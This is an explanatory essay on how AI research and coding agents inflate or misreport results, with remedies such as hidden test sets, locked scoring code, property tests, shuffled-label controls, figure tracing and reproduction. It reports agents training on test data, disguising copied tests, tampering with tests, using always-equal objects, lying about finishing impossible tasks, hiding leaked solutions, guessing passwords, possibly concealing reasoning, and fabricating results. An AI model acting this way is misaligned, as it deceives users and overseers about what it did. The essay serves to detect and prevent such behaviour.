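Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, provide data from which one can estimate this correlation. They compared 66 image classifiers on the same test set. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. Independent errors would have produced 62%. The classifiers therefore differed on 15% of the images instead of 38%, which implies a correlation of about 0.6. Applied to the example, this gives:

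| Variants tried | Gain with independent errors | Gain with a correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 20 | 2.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 4.1 points | 2.6 points |

Variants that differ in only one setting are probably even more alike, so their gain would be smaller still. The gain would also shrink if some variants really were better than others, because luck would then matter less.

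An agent can use each score to design its next attempt, which in theory can inflate the result much more than picking from a fixed list. This seems to happen rarely. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let Claude-based agents work on eight datasets for up to several hundred attempts each. The agents saw only their validation scores, which stayed close to their scores on data they never saw. Bertran and colleagues think this is because good methods are simple. A fresh agent could usually match the original result from a description of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves little room for quirks of the validation set.

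This is reassuring about large errors. But papers often claim improvements of only a point or two, and the table shows that selection alone can produce gains of that size.

### Newer agents

Luo and colleagues saw no agent train on test data, but more capable agents have since done so repeatedly. Rank and colleagues prohibited this and had an AI judge read the code from each run. The judge flagged 23 cases across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which trained the best models overall, had 12 flags in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

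Some cases were blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was meant to overfit. Claude Opus 4.6 once copied programming problems from the test and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to detect. GPT-5.1 Codex Max may have made an honest mistake when it trained on a part of a benchmark that was labelled "train" but contained the evaluation data.

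Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their own agent, AIRA2, on 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11 of them. They then read all the code and found that only six of the 11 were free of problems. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, extracted the test answers and looked them up. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with 0.78 for the best published result.

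To measure how often agents take such shortcuts, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built three artificial tasks. Each has a public test set, which the agent tries to do well on, and a hidden one. In the first task, many rows of data come from the same user, and the number to predict has this form:

y = (a part that depends on the measurements) + (a fixed offset for that user) + noise

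Without using leaked data, a model can learn only the first part. But the same users are in the training set and the public test set, so an agent can also recover the offset by looking up a user's past values. This lookup fails on the hidden test set, where all the users are new. In the second task, the training data contains near-copies of test items, and in the third, the labels are random.

AI judges decided that seven agents had exploited the shortcut in 82.5% of runs on the first task, 72.5% on the second and 16.3% on the third. In half the runs, the agents were told only to maximise the public score, so using the lookup arguably followed the instructions. The other half included an explicit warning against such shortcuts, but the overall rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference. Because the tasks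 include shortcuts on purpose, these rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary research is contaminated.

### What an auditor can see in the run log

For six of the seven agents that exploited a shortcut, the run logs showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of the runs that the judges agreed on. Finished papers seldom include this kind of evidence.

Luo and colleagues measured how much access to the run logs and code helps in detecting faults. For each of their four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the fault, and asked an AI model (a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash) whether each project had it. In one condition, the model received the task description, the finished paper and a list of things to look for. In the other, it also received the run logs and code.

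| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Detection rate with logs and code | False-alarm rate with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly chosen benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |

Guessing would give 50%, so checking the paper alone was almost useless. Suppose 30% of a batch of projects contain leakage. By the formula for passed work, about 34% of the projects that pass a check of the paper alone would contain leakage, which is no better than not checking. With logs and code, the figure is about 9%.

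The improvement in detecting leakage was measured on leaks the team created by hand, because real leakage was too rare in the two systems. They changed the code so that the training set included the test set, and edited the logs to match. This change was plain to see in the code but would hardly show in a paper. A disguised leak, like the renamed functions, would probably be harder to find. The comparison also didn't test the logs and the code separately, so either could account for most of the gain.

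Well-organised records also seem to make checking easier. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) presents a research system that saves its work at checkpoints and records where each result came from. AI auditors checked research claims more accurately with its records than with those of an ordinary coding agent or another research system, Kosmos. Its developers also used AI auditors to prevent test data from leaking and to detect forbidden downloads.

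A run log is good evidence only if the agent can't edit it. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) used separate software to record every file the agent's code opened and whether the file held training, validation or test data. Such a record can also reveal numbers that no run produced, but it can't show what a language model memorised before the experiment began.

### Which remedies work

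The most effective remedy is to deny the agent access to the test set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues split the data once, hid the labels and had a separate program compute every score. On a set of past data-science competitions, their agent ranked at the 71.8th percentile of entrants after 24 hours and the 76.0th after 72. When it computed its own scores on changing splits of the data, it ranked at the 56.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 56.3rd after 72. The hidden test set prevented some errors and led to better models, because the agent no longer pursued scores that were high by chance.

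But hiding a test set doesn't help if a public copy exists. The test set was also hidden from the agent that looked up the financial answers. Experiments on public benchmarks therefore also need restricted internet access, or new test items written after the language model's training ended.

The scoring program needs protection as well. In Atinafu and Cohen's tests with scripted attacks, locking only the scoring code or only the test data left the other exposed, while locking both stopped every attack. When AI agents replaced the scripts, locking the scoring code made a typical run take about 25% to 31% longer. Those agents used small models, so the tests are weak evidence of what a strong agent would try.

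An agent can also do well with much less feedback. Bertran and colleagues told their agents only whether each new model had beaten the previous best. On all eight datasets the agents did at least as well as before. Limited feedback also makes a statistical guarantee possible. With 5,000 validation items and at most 50 attempts, the score of the seventh successive improvement is within 4.7 points of its true value, with 95% confidence. But when the agents could read the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs, they overfitted by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints, and a fresh agent working from a short description could not reproduce those gains.

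Setting the metrics and benchmarks in advance takes little effort. Someone writes them down before the first run, and a script checks that the paper reports them. This check would have caught all 16 runs in which The AI Scientist v2 dropped both of the required metrics. It would not have caught the log-loss error, where the code computed the agreed metric incorrectly.

A count of all runs lets a reader judge how much of an improvement might be luck. The count must include failed and discarded runs, and repeats with different random starting points. If an agent tried 20 variants five times each and reported the best score, the count is 100, not 20. Correcting for the number of runs is imprecise because the correlation between their scores is usually unknown. Testing the winner once on fresh data is better, since luck on the old test set doesn't carry over.

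In a shuffled-label control, the researcher randomly reassigns the labels to the items and repeats the whole procedure, including preprocessing. Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. If it doesn't, the procedure is using labels it shouldn't have, or the metric is broken. This control takes one more run and would expose both the error in the patient example and the log-loss error.

However, the control misses several kinds of leakage. After shuffling, two copies of the same item usually have different labels, so memorising one no longer helps with the other, and the control doesn't detect the duplicates. Giving all copies of an item, or all rows from one user, the same random label fixes this. No similar fix exists for a language model that has memorised the true answers, because those answers score no better than guesses against shuffled labels.

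Duplicates and memorised test items have to be searched for directly. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA compared its models' later training data with 30 benchmarks. Exact text matching misses paraphrases and translations, so NVIDIA used two similarity measures to find possible matches and an AI judge to confirm them. It removed only 0.09% of the training samples, but these matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions, in 22 of the 30 benchmarks.

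A simpler text search can produce many false alarms that a person then has to check. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) scanned its agents' files and logs for phrases that might indicate leaked answers. The scan was deliberately oversensitive and returned 348 hits across seven tasks. A person read every hit, which would take almost 12 hours at two minutes each, and found no real leak. Many agents had used the phrase "ground truth" for their own test cases.

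Confirming that test data overlaps with training data doesn't tell you how much the overlap inflated the score. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.6%, 10.1% and 53.2% between the test items and the training evidence in three areas of biology. Removing the affected items changed the scores most where the overlap was largest, but even there the change was small.

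## Code that passes its tests, and reports and figures that misstate what was run

An agent that stays away from the test data can still produce a program that doesn't do its job, or a report that doesn't match what the program did. It helps to start with the code, because the numbers in a paper or figure are supposed to come from it.

### How a program can pass without doing the task

Suppose you ask an agent for a program that sorts lists of numbers, and you supply two tests. The list [3, 1, 2] should become [1, 2, 3], and [5, 4] should become [4, 5]. This line of Python passes both:

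`def sort(x): return [1, 2, 3] if len(x) == 3 else [4, 5]`

The program returns [1, 2, 3] for any list of three numbers and [4, 5] for everything else. This is easy to see in a single line, but a special case can be hard to find among hundreds of lines of working code. The checklist in *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, includes constants that match the tests' expected answers and code that detects whether a testing tool is running it. It recommends changing a suspicious input slightly. For example, if the input is changed to [3, 1, 7], the program still returns [1, 2, 3].

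Agents can also delete a failing test, mark it to be skipped, or replace the expected answer with whatever the program returns. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this "test-oracle tampering". *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, has a category for new tests that an agent presents as validation although they cannot fail, for example because they compare the output with itself. A changed test file doesn't prove that an agent cheated, so somebody has to read the change. *FrogNano* notes that when a submission edits a file that the official tests also edit, the reason is usually legitimate.

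Other tricks work without changing the test files. *Truthgate* (2026) lists several that models have used on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks altered so that no honest solution can pass. In Python, an object can define its own rule for equality, so a program can return an object that counts as equal to anything and pass a test that compares it with 7. A program can also count its own calls and give different answers to the same input, which lets it pass two contradictory tests.

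Code can swallow errors without any intent to cheat. Programs often contain an instruction for what to do when a step fails. If the instruction is to return 0 or skip the item, a test that only looks for crashes will pass. An experiment meant to use 10,000 files could skip the 4,000 it can't read and report its accuracy on the rest without warning. *TestJack* recommends testing with inputs that should succeed and that run through the code this instruction covers. If one of them produces the fallback value, the program has a fault it isn't reporting.

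### How often agents cheat or misreport

Impossible tasks are useful for measuring this behaviour because honest success is ruled out. Anthropic gives its models impossible coding tasks and counts how often they try to cheat the tests, first with ordinary instructions and then with an added instruction not to. These rates come from two summaries of the company's reports, longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* and *Reward Hacking*:

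| Model | Tried to cheat by default | With an instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts each. If so, the gap between 45% and 37.5% is only three attempts and could easily be chance. The instruction would then have reduced cheating by Opus 4.7 from 18 attempts to 5, which is much less likely to be chance. So a sentence in the instructions may help a great deal, though Opus 4.7 still cheated in one attempt in eight.

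A model that can't complete a task may also claim that it has. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo found no deception in its other tests of this kind, so the 29% applies only to this impossible task.

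The rates are far lower across a broad mix of tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. An automatic classifier compared the model's final report with its actions in a large number of training tasks and found a contradiction in 0.18% of them. The figure for Opus 4.6 was 0.59%. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, highlights a different measure, the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, which fell from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% for Fable 5.

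Attempts to cheat remain common. On the training tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent Claude models, each model tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes. These attempts rarely succeeded. In a large family of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes.

The same model was less open about where its answers came from. Anthropic gave it coding tasks in which the solution was already in the project's files, for example in an older version of the code. 70.1% of the time, it used the leaked solution without telling the user. The sample was small, but the result shows how a report can mislead without saying anything false. A reader told that the model had fixed the fault would think it more capable than it was.

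Training may encourage such behaviour by accident. Some of Anthropic's training tasks opened on a login screen but supplied no password, and models that guessed one earned more reward. In later tests on new tasks, every Claude model tried to guess passwords every time. Anthropic then examined all its training tasks that involve operating a computer's graphical interface and found that about half rewarded cheating or made it possible.

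A model that cheats on tests can make the resulting measurement unusable. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more in these tests than any other publicly available model had. METR estimated anywhere from 11.3 to over 270 hours for the model, depending on how it treated the cheating, and did not consider any of these values reliable.

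OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, seems much more honest about its work than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) found that Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra on coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonest reports. When a search tool was broken, Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra did.

Part of the improvement could be better concealment. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that a sharp fall in bad behaviour might make it more worried, because models may have learned to evade detection. OpenAI found that Astra controls its visible reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. But some of Astra's gains were in actions that are hard to hide. In one set of very difficult hacking problems, Sol attacked an off-limits part of the test system in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did.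 Concealed reasoning alone would not produce that difference, although a model may also behave better when it suspects it is being tested.

### Tests that are harder to cheat

The simplest defence is to grade with tests the agent has never seen. In OpenAI's Monorepo-Bench, a model makes a described change to the company's own code and a hidden test grades the result. Hidden tests catch most code written to handle only particular test inputs, because the agent doesn't know which inputs to prepare for. They also make it pointless to weaken the visible tests, provided the grader uses its own copies.

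An object that compares equal to everything would still pass. The grader can prevent this by running the program separately and comparing its output as plain text. Comparator takes a similar precaution by exporting a Lean proof as plain data before checking it. Agents also sometimes find hidden tests. *FrogNano* lists cases in which an agent gets them from a later version of the project or over the network.

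Hiding a test doesn't make it more thorough. The Django test that tried only the password "secret", for example, would have been just as weak if it had been hidden.

Randomised property tests can cover far more inputs. The tester states a property that must hold for every input, rather than writing out expected answers, and software generates hundreds or thousands of inputs to check it. For sorting, one property is that no number in the output is smaller than the number before it. The one-line program above satisfies this for every list, and so would a program that always returns an empty list. Both fail a second property, that the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input. As with formal statements, a program can satisfy an incomplete set of properties without doing what the tester wanted.

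The chance of finding a fault depends on how many inputs trigger it. If a share *q* of the generated inputs does so, then *n* independent tests find it with this probability:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1% of inputs, 300 tests have a 95% chance of finding it. If it affects one input in a million, the chance is 0.03%. Property tests are therefore good at exposing programs that work only on the examples, but they are unlikely to find rare faults unless the tester targets them.

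If a trusted program already does the same job, the tester can run both on the same inputs and compare the answers. This requires no list of properties, and it works well when an agent rewrites slow code to make it faster, which is a common task. It misses any mistake that both programs share. It can also reject correct code when the task allows several right answers and the trusted program gives only one, as happened with some of the stricter tests that Yu and colleagues wrote.

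In research code, a calculation by hand can serve as the reference. For example, it would have exposed the agent's log-loss function that returned 0 for any predictions. A model that assigns a probability of one third to each of three outcomes has a log-loss of ln 3, about 1.10, whatever the right answers are, so a result of 0 for those predictions would have shown that the function was broken. This test takes a minute and would be worth running on every scoring function before the first experiment.

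### What a proof about a program leaves out

A proof can cover every input instead of a sample. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved in Lean that it works. One of the main theorems concerns any data smaller than one gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

This theorem would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged when compressing or decompressing. But lean-zip's other proofs rule out such a program because they cover the steps of the compression format.

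*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 post, describes an attempt to find faults in a program verified with Lean. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not know anyone had verified the code, and asked it to look for faults. Claude mainly used fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and detect crashes. It also wrote 48 hostile files by hand, modelled on known weaknesses in zlib. After about 19 hours and 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two bugs outside that code.

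The first was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. (This is separate from the kernel, so the bug could not make Lean accept a false proof.) To store n bytes, the runtime sets aside n + 24. It holds the total as a 64-bit number, which starts again from 0 on reaching 2⁶⁴. If a file claims to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum is:

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23

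The runtime then sets aside 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. Attackers often exploit errors of this kind. This bug affected every version of Lean at the time, and a 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger it.

Purely random testing would almost certainly have missed it, because only 24 of the 2⁶⁴ possible sizes cause the problem. Testing 105 million random sizes would have had about a one in seven billion chance of including one of them. Good fuzzers, and people who know how such programs fail, try extreme values on purpose.

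The second bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which no theorems covered. It accepted the size stated in the file without checking it and ran out of memory. The ordinary unzip program first compares the stated size with the actual file, so running both programs on the same malicious archive would have exposed the difference.

The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but it can't be credited entirely to the proofs. Lean is designed to prevent most memory errors even in unverified programs. The fuzzers also looked mainly for crashes, whereas the theorem is about whether the data comes back unchanged. The audit is better evidence about where the remaining bugs were. One was in a part without a specification, and the other was in software that the proofs assumed to be correct. The post points to the same pattern in CompCert, a verified compiler. A 2011 study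 found bugs in its unverified front end but none in the parts that had been proved correct.

### Reports of experiments that never took place

Anthropic describes a small example of an invented result. An early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game, offered two strategies, and told the user that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it could not run code in that conversation. Anthropic's researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and its output at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". If the translation is accurate, the false claim was not simply the result of confusion.

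Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, measured how common unsupported results are in AI-written papers. Their system, FabScore, starts with a paper and its code. An AI coding agent lists every numerical result in the tables and the results section, along with each figure, and treats each one as a separate claim. It reads the code and any saved results to see whether they support the claim. If reading doesn't settle the matter, it runs the code. Finally it gives each claim one of six verdicts:

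| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, saved results or a new run support the claim | 50.0% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the data in the paper | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code carries out a different procedure | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The code produces different numbers | 3.0% |
| No code files, or insufficient evidence | Nobody can tell from the available material | 28.8% for the two together |

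If a claim has several faults, FabScore records the earliest, so wrong data takes priority over a wrong procedure. The team applied it to 144 papers, where the three kinds of fabrication together account for 21.2% of the 6,978 claims.

Chen and colleagues use "fabrication" for any mismatch between the paper and the code or its output, including honest mistakes. About a quarter of the experiment fabrications were formulas or metrics that the agent had implemented wrongly. The largest group, 44.6%, consisted of simulated or hard-coded values in place of part of the experiment. This group, about 524 claims or 7.5% of the total, is much closer to the ordinary meaning of fabrication, which is making something up.

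One conference submission reported a success rate of 85.5%, defined as the share of trials that reached a goal, but its code ran no such trials to obtain that figure. The code added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85, which also produced a realistic-looking margin of error. In another paper, a table gave an improvement of about 10 percentage points, but the saved results file recorded 2.2.

Agents4Science was a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as the main author. Sixteen of the 27 accepted papers (59.3%) contained at least one fabrication, as did 22 of 27 rejected ones (81.5%). With so few papers, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. People had also worked on these submissions, but their involvement did not prevent the fabrications.

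These figures don't measure the current rate of fabrication across all AI research. More than half of the claims come from that one conference, and some of the other papers come from a system released in 2024. FARS, the newest system in the study, had fabrications in only 0.4% of its claims and in three of its 30 papers. One faulty script can also spoil a whole table, and FabScore then counts every cell as a fabricated claim. The 38 affected conference papers averaged 27 fabricated claims each.

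Human experts reviewed the 144 fabrications that FabScore had flagged in 30 papers and confirmed 142 of them under the study's definition, a precision of 98.6%. They did not search for fabrications that FabScore had missed, so the study does not measure what share of fabrications it detects.

A comparison within the study puts a rough upper limit on the share of fabrications found. A different coding agent, Codex, flagged 337 claims in the same 30 papers, and the experts confirmed 270 of them as fabrications. The version with 98.6% precision found 142, so it caught at most 53% of the total. This assumes that the two agents divided the papers into claims in the same way. If they did, the 21.2% is probably too low. The team chose the more precise agent because a false accusation of fabrication is serious. Someone who only wants to know which claims to recheck might prefer Codex.

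AI reviewers at the conference had raised concerns about only 13.8% of the fabrications that FabScore found. They did best on data fabrications, at 51.9%, and worst on experiment fabrications, at 10.2%. They caught most of these by noticing that a paper contradicted itself, and very few by comparing the paper with its code. Such reviewers have little to notice when a paper's invented numbers agree with each other, which fits what Luo and colleagues found when their AI auditor saw only the finished paper.

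### Figures that do not show what their labels say

A plotting program doesn't check that the labels it receives match the data. Many scripts keep the labels in a separate list from the data. If a script draws the old method first and the new method second, but lists their names in the opposite order, the legend is swapped and a normal-looking figure shows the opposite of the real result.

A report can also name the wrong model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 concludes that "GPT-5.4 Thinking" falls below the company's threshold for AI self-improvement, although the results that follow are about GPT-5.5. The sentence is probably left over from the previous card.

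Stale data causes a similar problem when a researcher fixes a mistake and repeats the experiment, but the figure still uses the old results file. Published numbers can go out of date in the same way. Anthropic (2025) corrected its results for one set of impossible coding tasks in the Claude Opus 4 system card on 2 September 2025, four weeks after publishing the right numbers in a different document. Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because it described a grading change that the company had not yet made when it ran the published tests. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after publication because it had set up the evaluation wrongly. These companies have large teams and good reasons to be careful, so such mistakes are probably at least as common in papers that an agent writes in a few hours.

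Some figures are not based on any data. In a paper on detecting anomalies in networks, the agent claimed an improvement of 15% to 30% on real datasets. Chen and colleagues found the scores typed into the code, starting with 0.85 for the paper's own method, along with a comment about creating synthetic data "for demonstration".

Wrong units are easier to spot when they produce absurd values, such as the 8,500% that results when a program converts 0.85 to a percentage twice. Confusing percent with percentage points is harder to notice. A rise in accuracy from 40% to 50% is a gain of 10 percentage points but an improvement of 25%, so an axis labelled "improvement (%)" could mean either.

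A truncated axis shows the right numbers in a misleading way. Suppose two methods score 80 and 82. On an axis that starts at 78, the second bar is twice as tall as the first, although the score is only 2.5% higher. Cutting off the top of the scale is less misleading because the bars keep their proportions, but it makes small values fill the chart. Anthropic cuts off the top in many charts of its models' misbehaviour, which it scores from 0 to 10, and says so in the captions. A reader who skips the caption could mistake a minor problem for a serious one.

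### Checking a figure

An AI model asked whether a figure looks right may misread the plot, for example by misjudging which of two close lines is higher.

A model that looks at a plot can catch a missing label, an axis that doesn't start at zero or an impossible value. However well it reads images, it needs the underlying data to catch most other faults, because a figure with a swapped legend or last month's data has nothing visibly wrong with it.

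The next check is to delete the image and regenerate it from the raw results with a single script. If the new figure differs from the published one, the old one was stale or someone had edited it by hand. If the script runs without opening a results file, the numbers are hard-coded. Chen and colleagues apply a similar rule in FabScore. When it judges a figure without running any code, a finished image doesn't count as evidence, and the agent has to find data that matches the plotted values. Once the script exists, this check takes almost no effort and can run automatically whenever the results change.

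But a script with swapped labels will produce the same swapped labels every time. Tracing one point back by hand can catch this. If the line for the new method reaches 86% at the end of training, the checker finds the 86 in the results file, notes which run it came from, and opens that run's settings to see which method it used. It is best to choose a point where the lines are far apart, because a swap is then easy to see. The trace also reveals a wrong unit, and the settings show whether the run used the dataset and number of repeats given in the caption. This takes a few minutes if the agent kept a run log. If the number can't be traced, the figure should not be in the paper.

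A checker has to trace the value all the way to the code that computed it. The invented success rate of 85.5% might well have appeared in a results file, with a matching figure, and only the line that set the base rate to 0.85 showed that it was invented.

Tracing one point is enough to find a fault that affects a whole line or table, but finding isolated errors takes more traces. In the 38 affected conference papers, very roughly 38% of the claims were fabricated, if those papers were of average length. Tracing one randomly chosen claim in such a paper would find a fabrication 38% of the time, and tracing five would find at least one about 91% of the time. These odds assume that every affected paper has the same share of fabricated claims. In a paper with two fabricated claims out of 70, five traces would find at least one only about 14% of the time, so it makes sense to start with the numbers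 that the conclusion depends on.

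## What repeating an experiment can and cannot catch

Tracing a number back to the run that produced it confirms that the run took place, but not that a second run would give the same result. Repeating the experiment can test that. However, a repeat exposes an error only if it changes something the error depends on.

### Four ways to repeat an experiment

The easiest way to repeat an experiment is to run it again unchanged. It takes slightly more work to change only the random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator. The seed determines, for example, a model's starting values and the order of its training data. A checker can also rewrite the code from the written description, or use new data or a new model.

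| What changes | Errors it can expose | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Missing files, hand-edited or outdated numbers | Leaked test data, bugs, wrong metrics, lucky seeds |
| The random seeds | Results that came from a lucky run | Leaked test data, bugs, wrong metrics, luck in the choice of test items |
| The code | Bugs in the original, steps that the paper omits or misdescribes | Faults in the data or in the design that the paper describes |
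| The data or the model | Results that hold for only one dataset or model, memorised test items | A metric that doesn't measure what the claim is about, bugs in any code that both studies use |

The order of cost is only approximate. A script can sometimes generate new data for almost nothing, while running a large model with dozens of new seeds could be very expensive.

The researcher described earlier picked the 20 measurements that best matched a coin toss across all 100 patients, and only then set some patients aside for testing. Rerunning her code gives the same inflated score, and new random seeds give similar ones. If her paper describes the selection step accurately, a new implementation that follows the paper will include that step and inflate the score too. Her finished model would score about 50% on 100 new patients. But if someone repeated her whole procedure on those patients,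 they would find 20 other measurements that match by chance, and the score would be too high again.

Rewriting the code is the best way to catch programming mistakes. The agent's log-loss function returned 0 for any predictions, so rerunning it with a new seed or dataset would have given 0 again. Anyone who wrote their own scoring function would have got a different number.

Even a plain rerun can go wrong if the program reads old results from a saved file. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), UniPat AI's test of research agents, guards against this. Its evaluators delete all outputs, copy only the submitted files into a fresh environment without internet access, and run them there. They grade only the outputs of this new run.

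### How many seeds a comparison needs

Suppose a new training method is truly 1 point better than the old one, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If you run each method once, the worse method gets the higher score about 32% of the time.

The usual formula for the number of runs per method is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the true difference. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that the test reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the test detects a real difference of size δ 80% of the time. With σ = 1.5 and δ = 1, this gives:

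n = 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 / 1 ≈ 35.3

That means 36 runs per method, or 72 in total. The number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference of half a point takes about 142 runs per method, and detecting 2 points takes about nine.

With five runs per method, the chance of detecting the 1-point improvement is only about 18%. The measured difference has to exceed about 1.9 points to count as significant, so any significant result would make the improvement look at least almost twice as large as it is.

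Researchers can reduce the number of runs they need by pairing them, using the same seeds and data splits for both methods. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, half as many runs are enough. But extra seeds don't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of test items, which had a standard error of 1.3 points in the earlier example with 1,000 items.

### How well AI agents repeat published work

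Much of the work in a reproduction is installing old software, fixing file paths and finding the right script. AI agents have become good at this. In CORE-Bench, a benchmark introduced in 2024, agents rerun the code of papers that are known to reproduce. The best agent at the time solved 19% of the hardest tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 100% for the best agent and 97.4% for several others on a corrected version with 39 tasks.

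In a small randomised trial, five people tried to reproduce results from 20 papers. Working alone took 2.11 times as long as working with an agent, and the agent needed no help in 19 of 25 sessions. All five were co-authors of the study, and nobody had independently established the right answers, so the trial is evidence about speed rather than accuracy.

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, SocSci-Repro-Bench, with 221 tasks from 54 papers. A typical task asks for one coefficient or a reading from one plot. The team kept only results that came out the same in three manual runs, plus ten tasks that are impossible because data or code is missing. They removed names and titles from the files, blocked web searches and ran each agent three times. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 93.4% of the tasks and got every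 task right for 78.0% of the papers. For Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, the figures were 62.1% and 35.8%. Because the team had already excluded studies whose code didn't work, these figures measure how well the agents perform, not how reproducible social science is.

Agents do worse when they have to rebuild part of the experiment. In PaperBench, an early test, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The best agent scored 27% and human experts scored 41%, according to Alizadeh and colleagues.

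In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave agents whatever the original researchers had released for 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. They chose in advance one number from each paper for the agent to reproduce. An AI auditor then graded the logs and outputs rather than the agent's report. *PAPERBENCHX* covers fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics, where the agent also has to operate specialised simulation software.

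| Test | What the agent receives | Fully reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | Code and data known to work | 100% of 39 tasks |
| SocSci-Repro-Bench | Code and data mostly known to work, without names | 78% of 54 papers |
| RECLAIM | Code, data and trained models | 41% of 34 papers |
| RECLAIM | Code and data, but no trained models | 27% of 33 papers |
| RECLAIM | Public data, but no code | 15% of 33 papers |
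| *PAPERBENCHX* | The paper, a task description and the scientific software | 14% of 93 tasks |

The RECLAIM figures probably understate what the best agents can do, since Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money. But *PAPERBENCHX* included leading models such as GPT-6 Astra, and no agent fully reproduced more than 13 of its 93 tasks. The best average score for partial progress was 59%, so agents often completed much of a task without finishing it.

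An agent's own verdict about whether it succeeded is unreliable. In RECLAIM, MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed only ten of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19, but the auditor confirmed 27. Nadgir and colleagues asked agents how confident they were and found that the answers separated correct results from incorrect ones no better than chance.

### Adjusting the method until the numbers match

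An agent that knows the published number can keep rerunning the experiment until it gets a match. Suppose a paper reports 82% but the method really averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between seeds. A single run has about an 11% chance of landing within half a point of 82. An agent that tries up to 20 seeds and stops at the first match will appear to confirm the paper's result about 90% of the time. If it can also change the settings or leave out data that doesn't fit, it may need fewer attempts.

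Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether instructions can encourage this. They gave the agents the original paper and told them to explore defensible alternatives and choose the results closest to the published ones. Under this instruction, Claude Code correctly reported that the result could not be reproduced in only 70% of the impossible tasks. In the rest, it made up a plausible answer from numbers in the paper.

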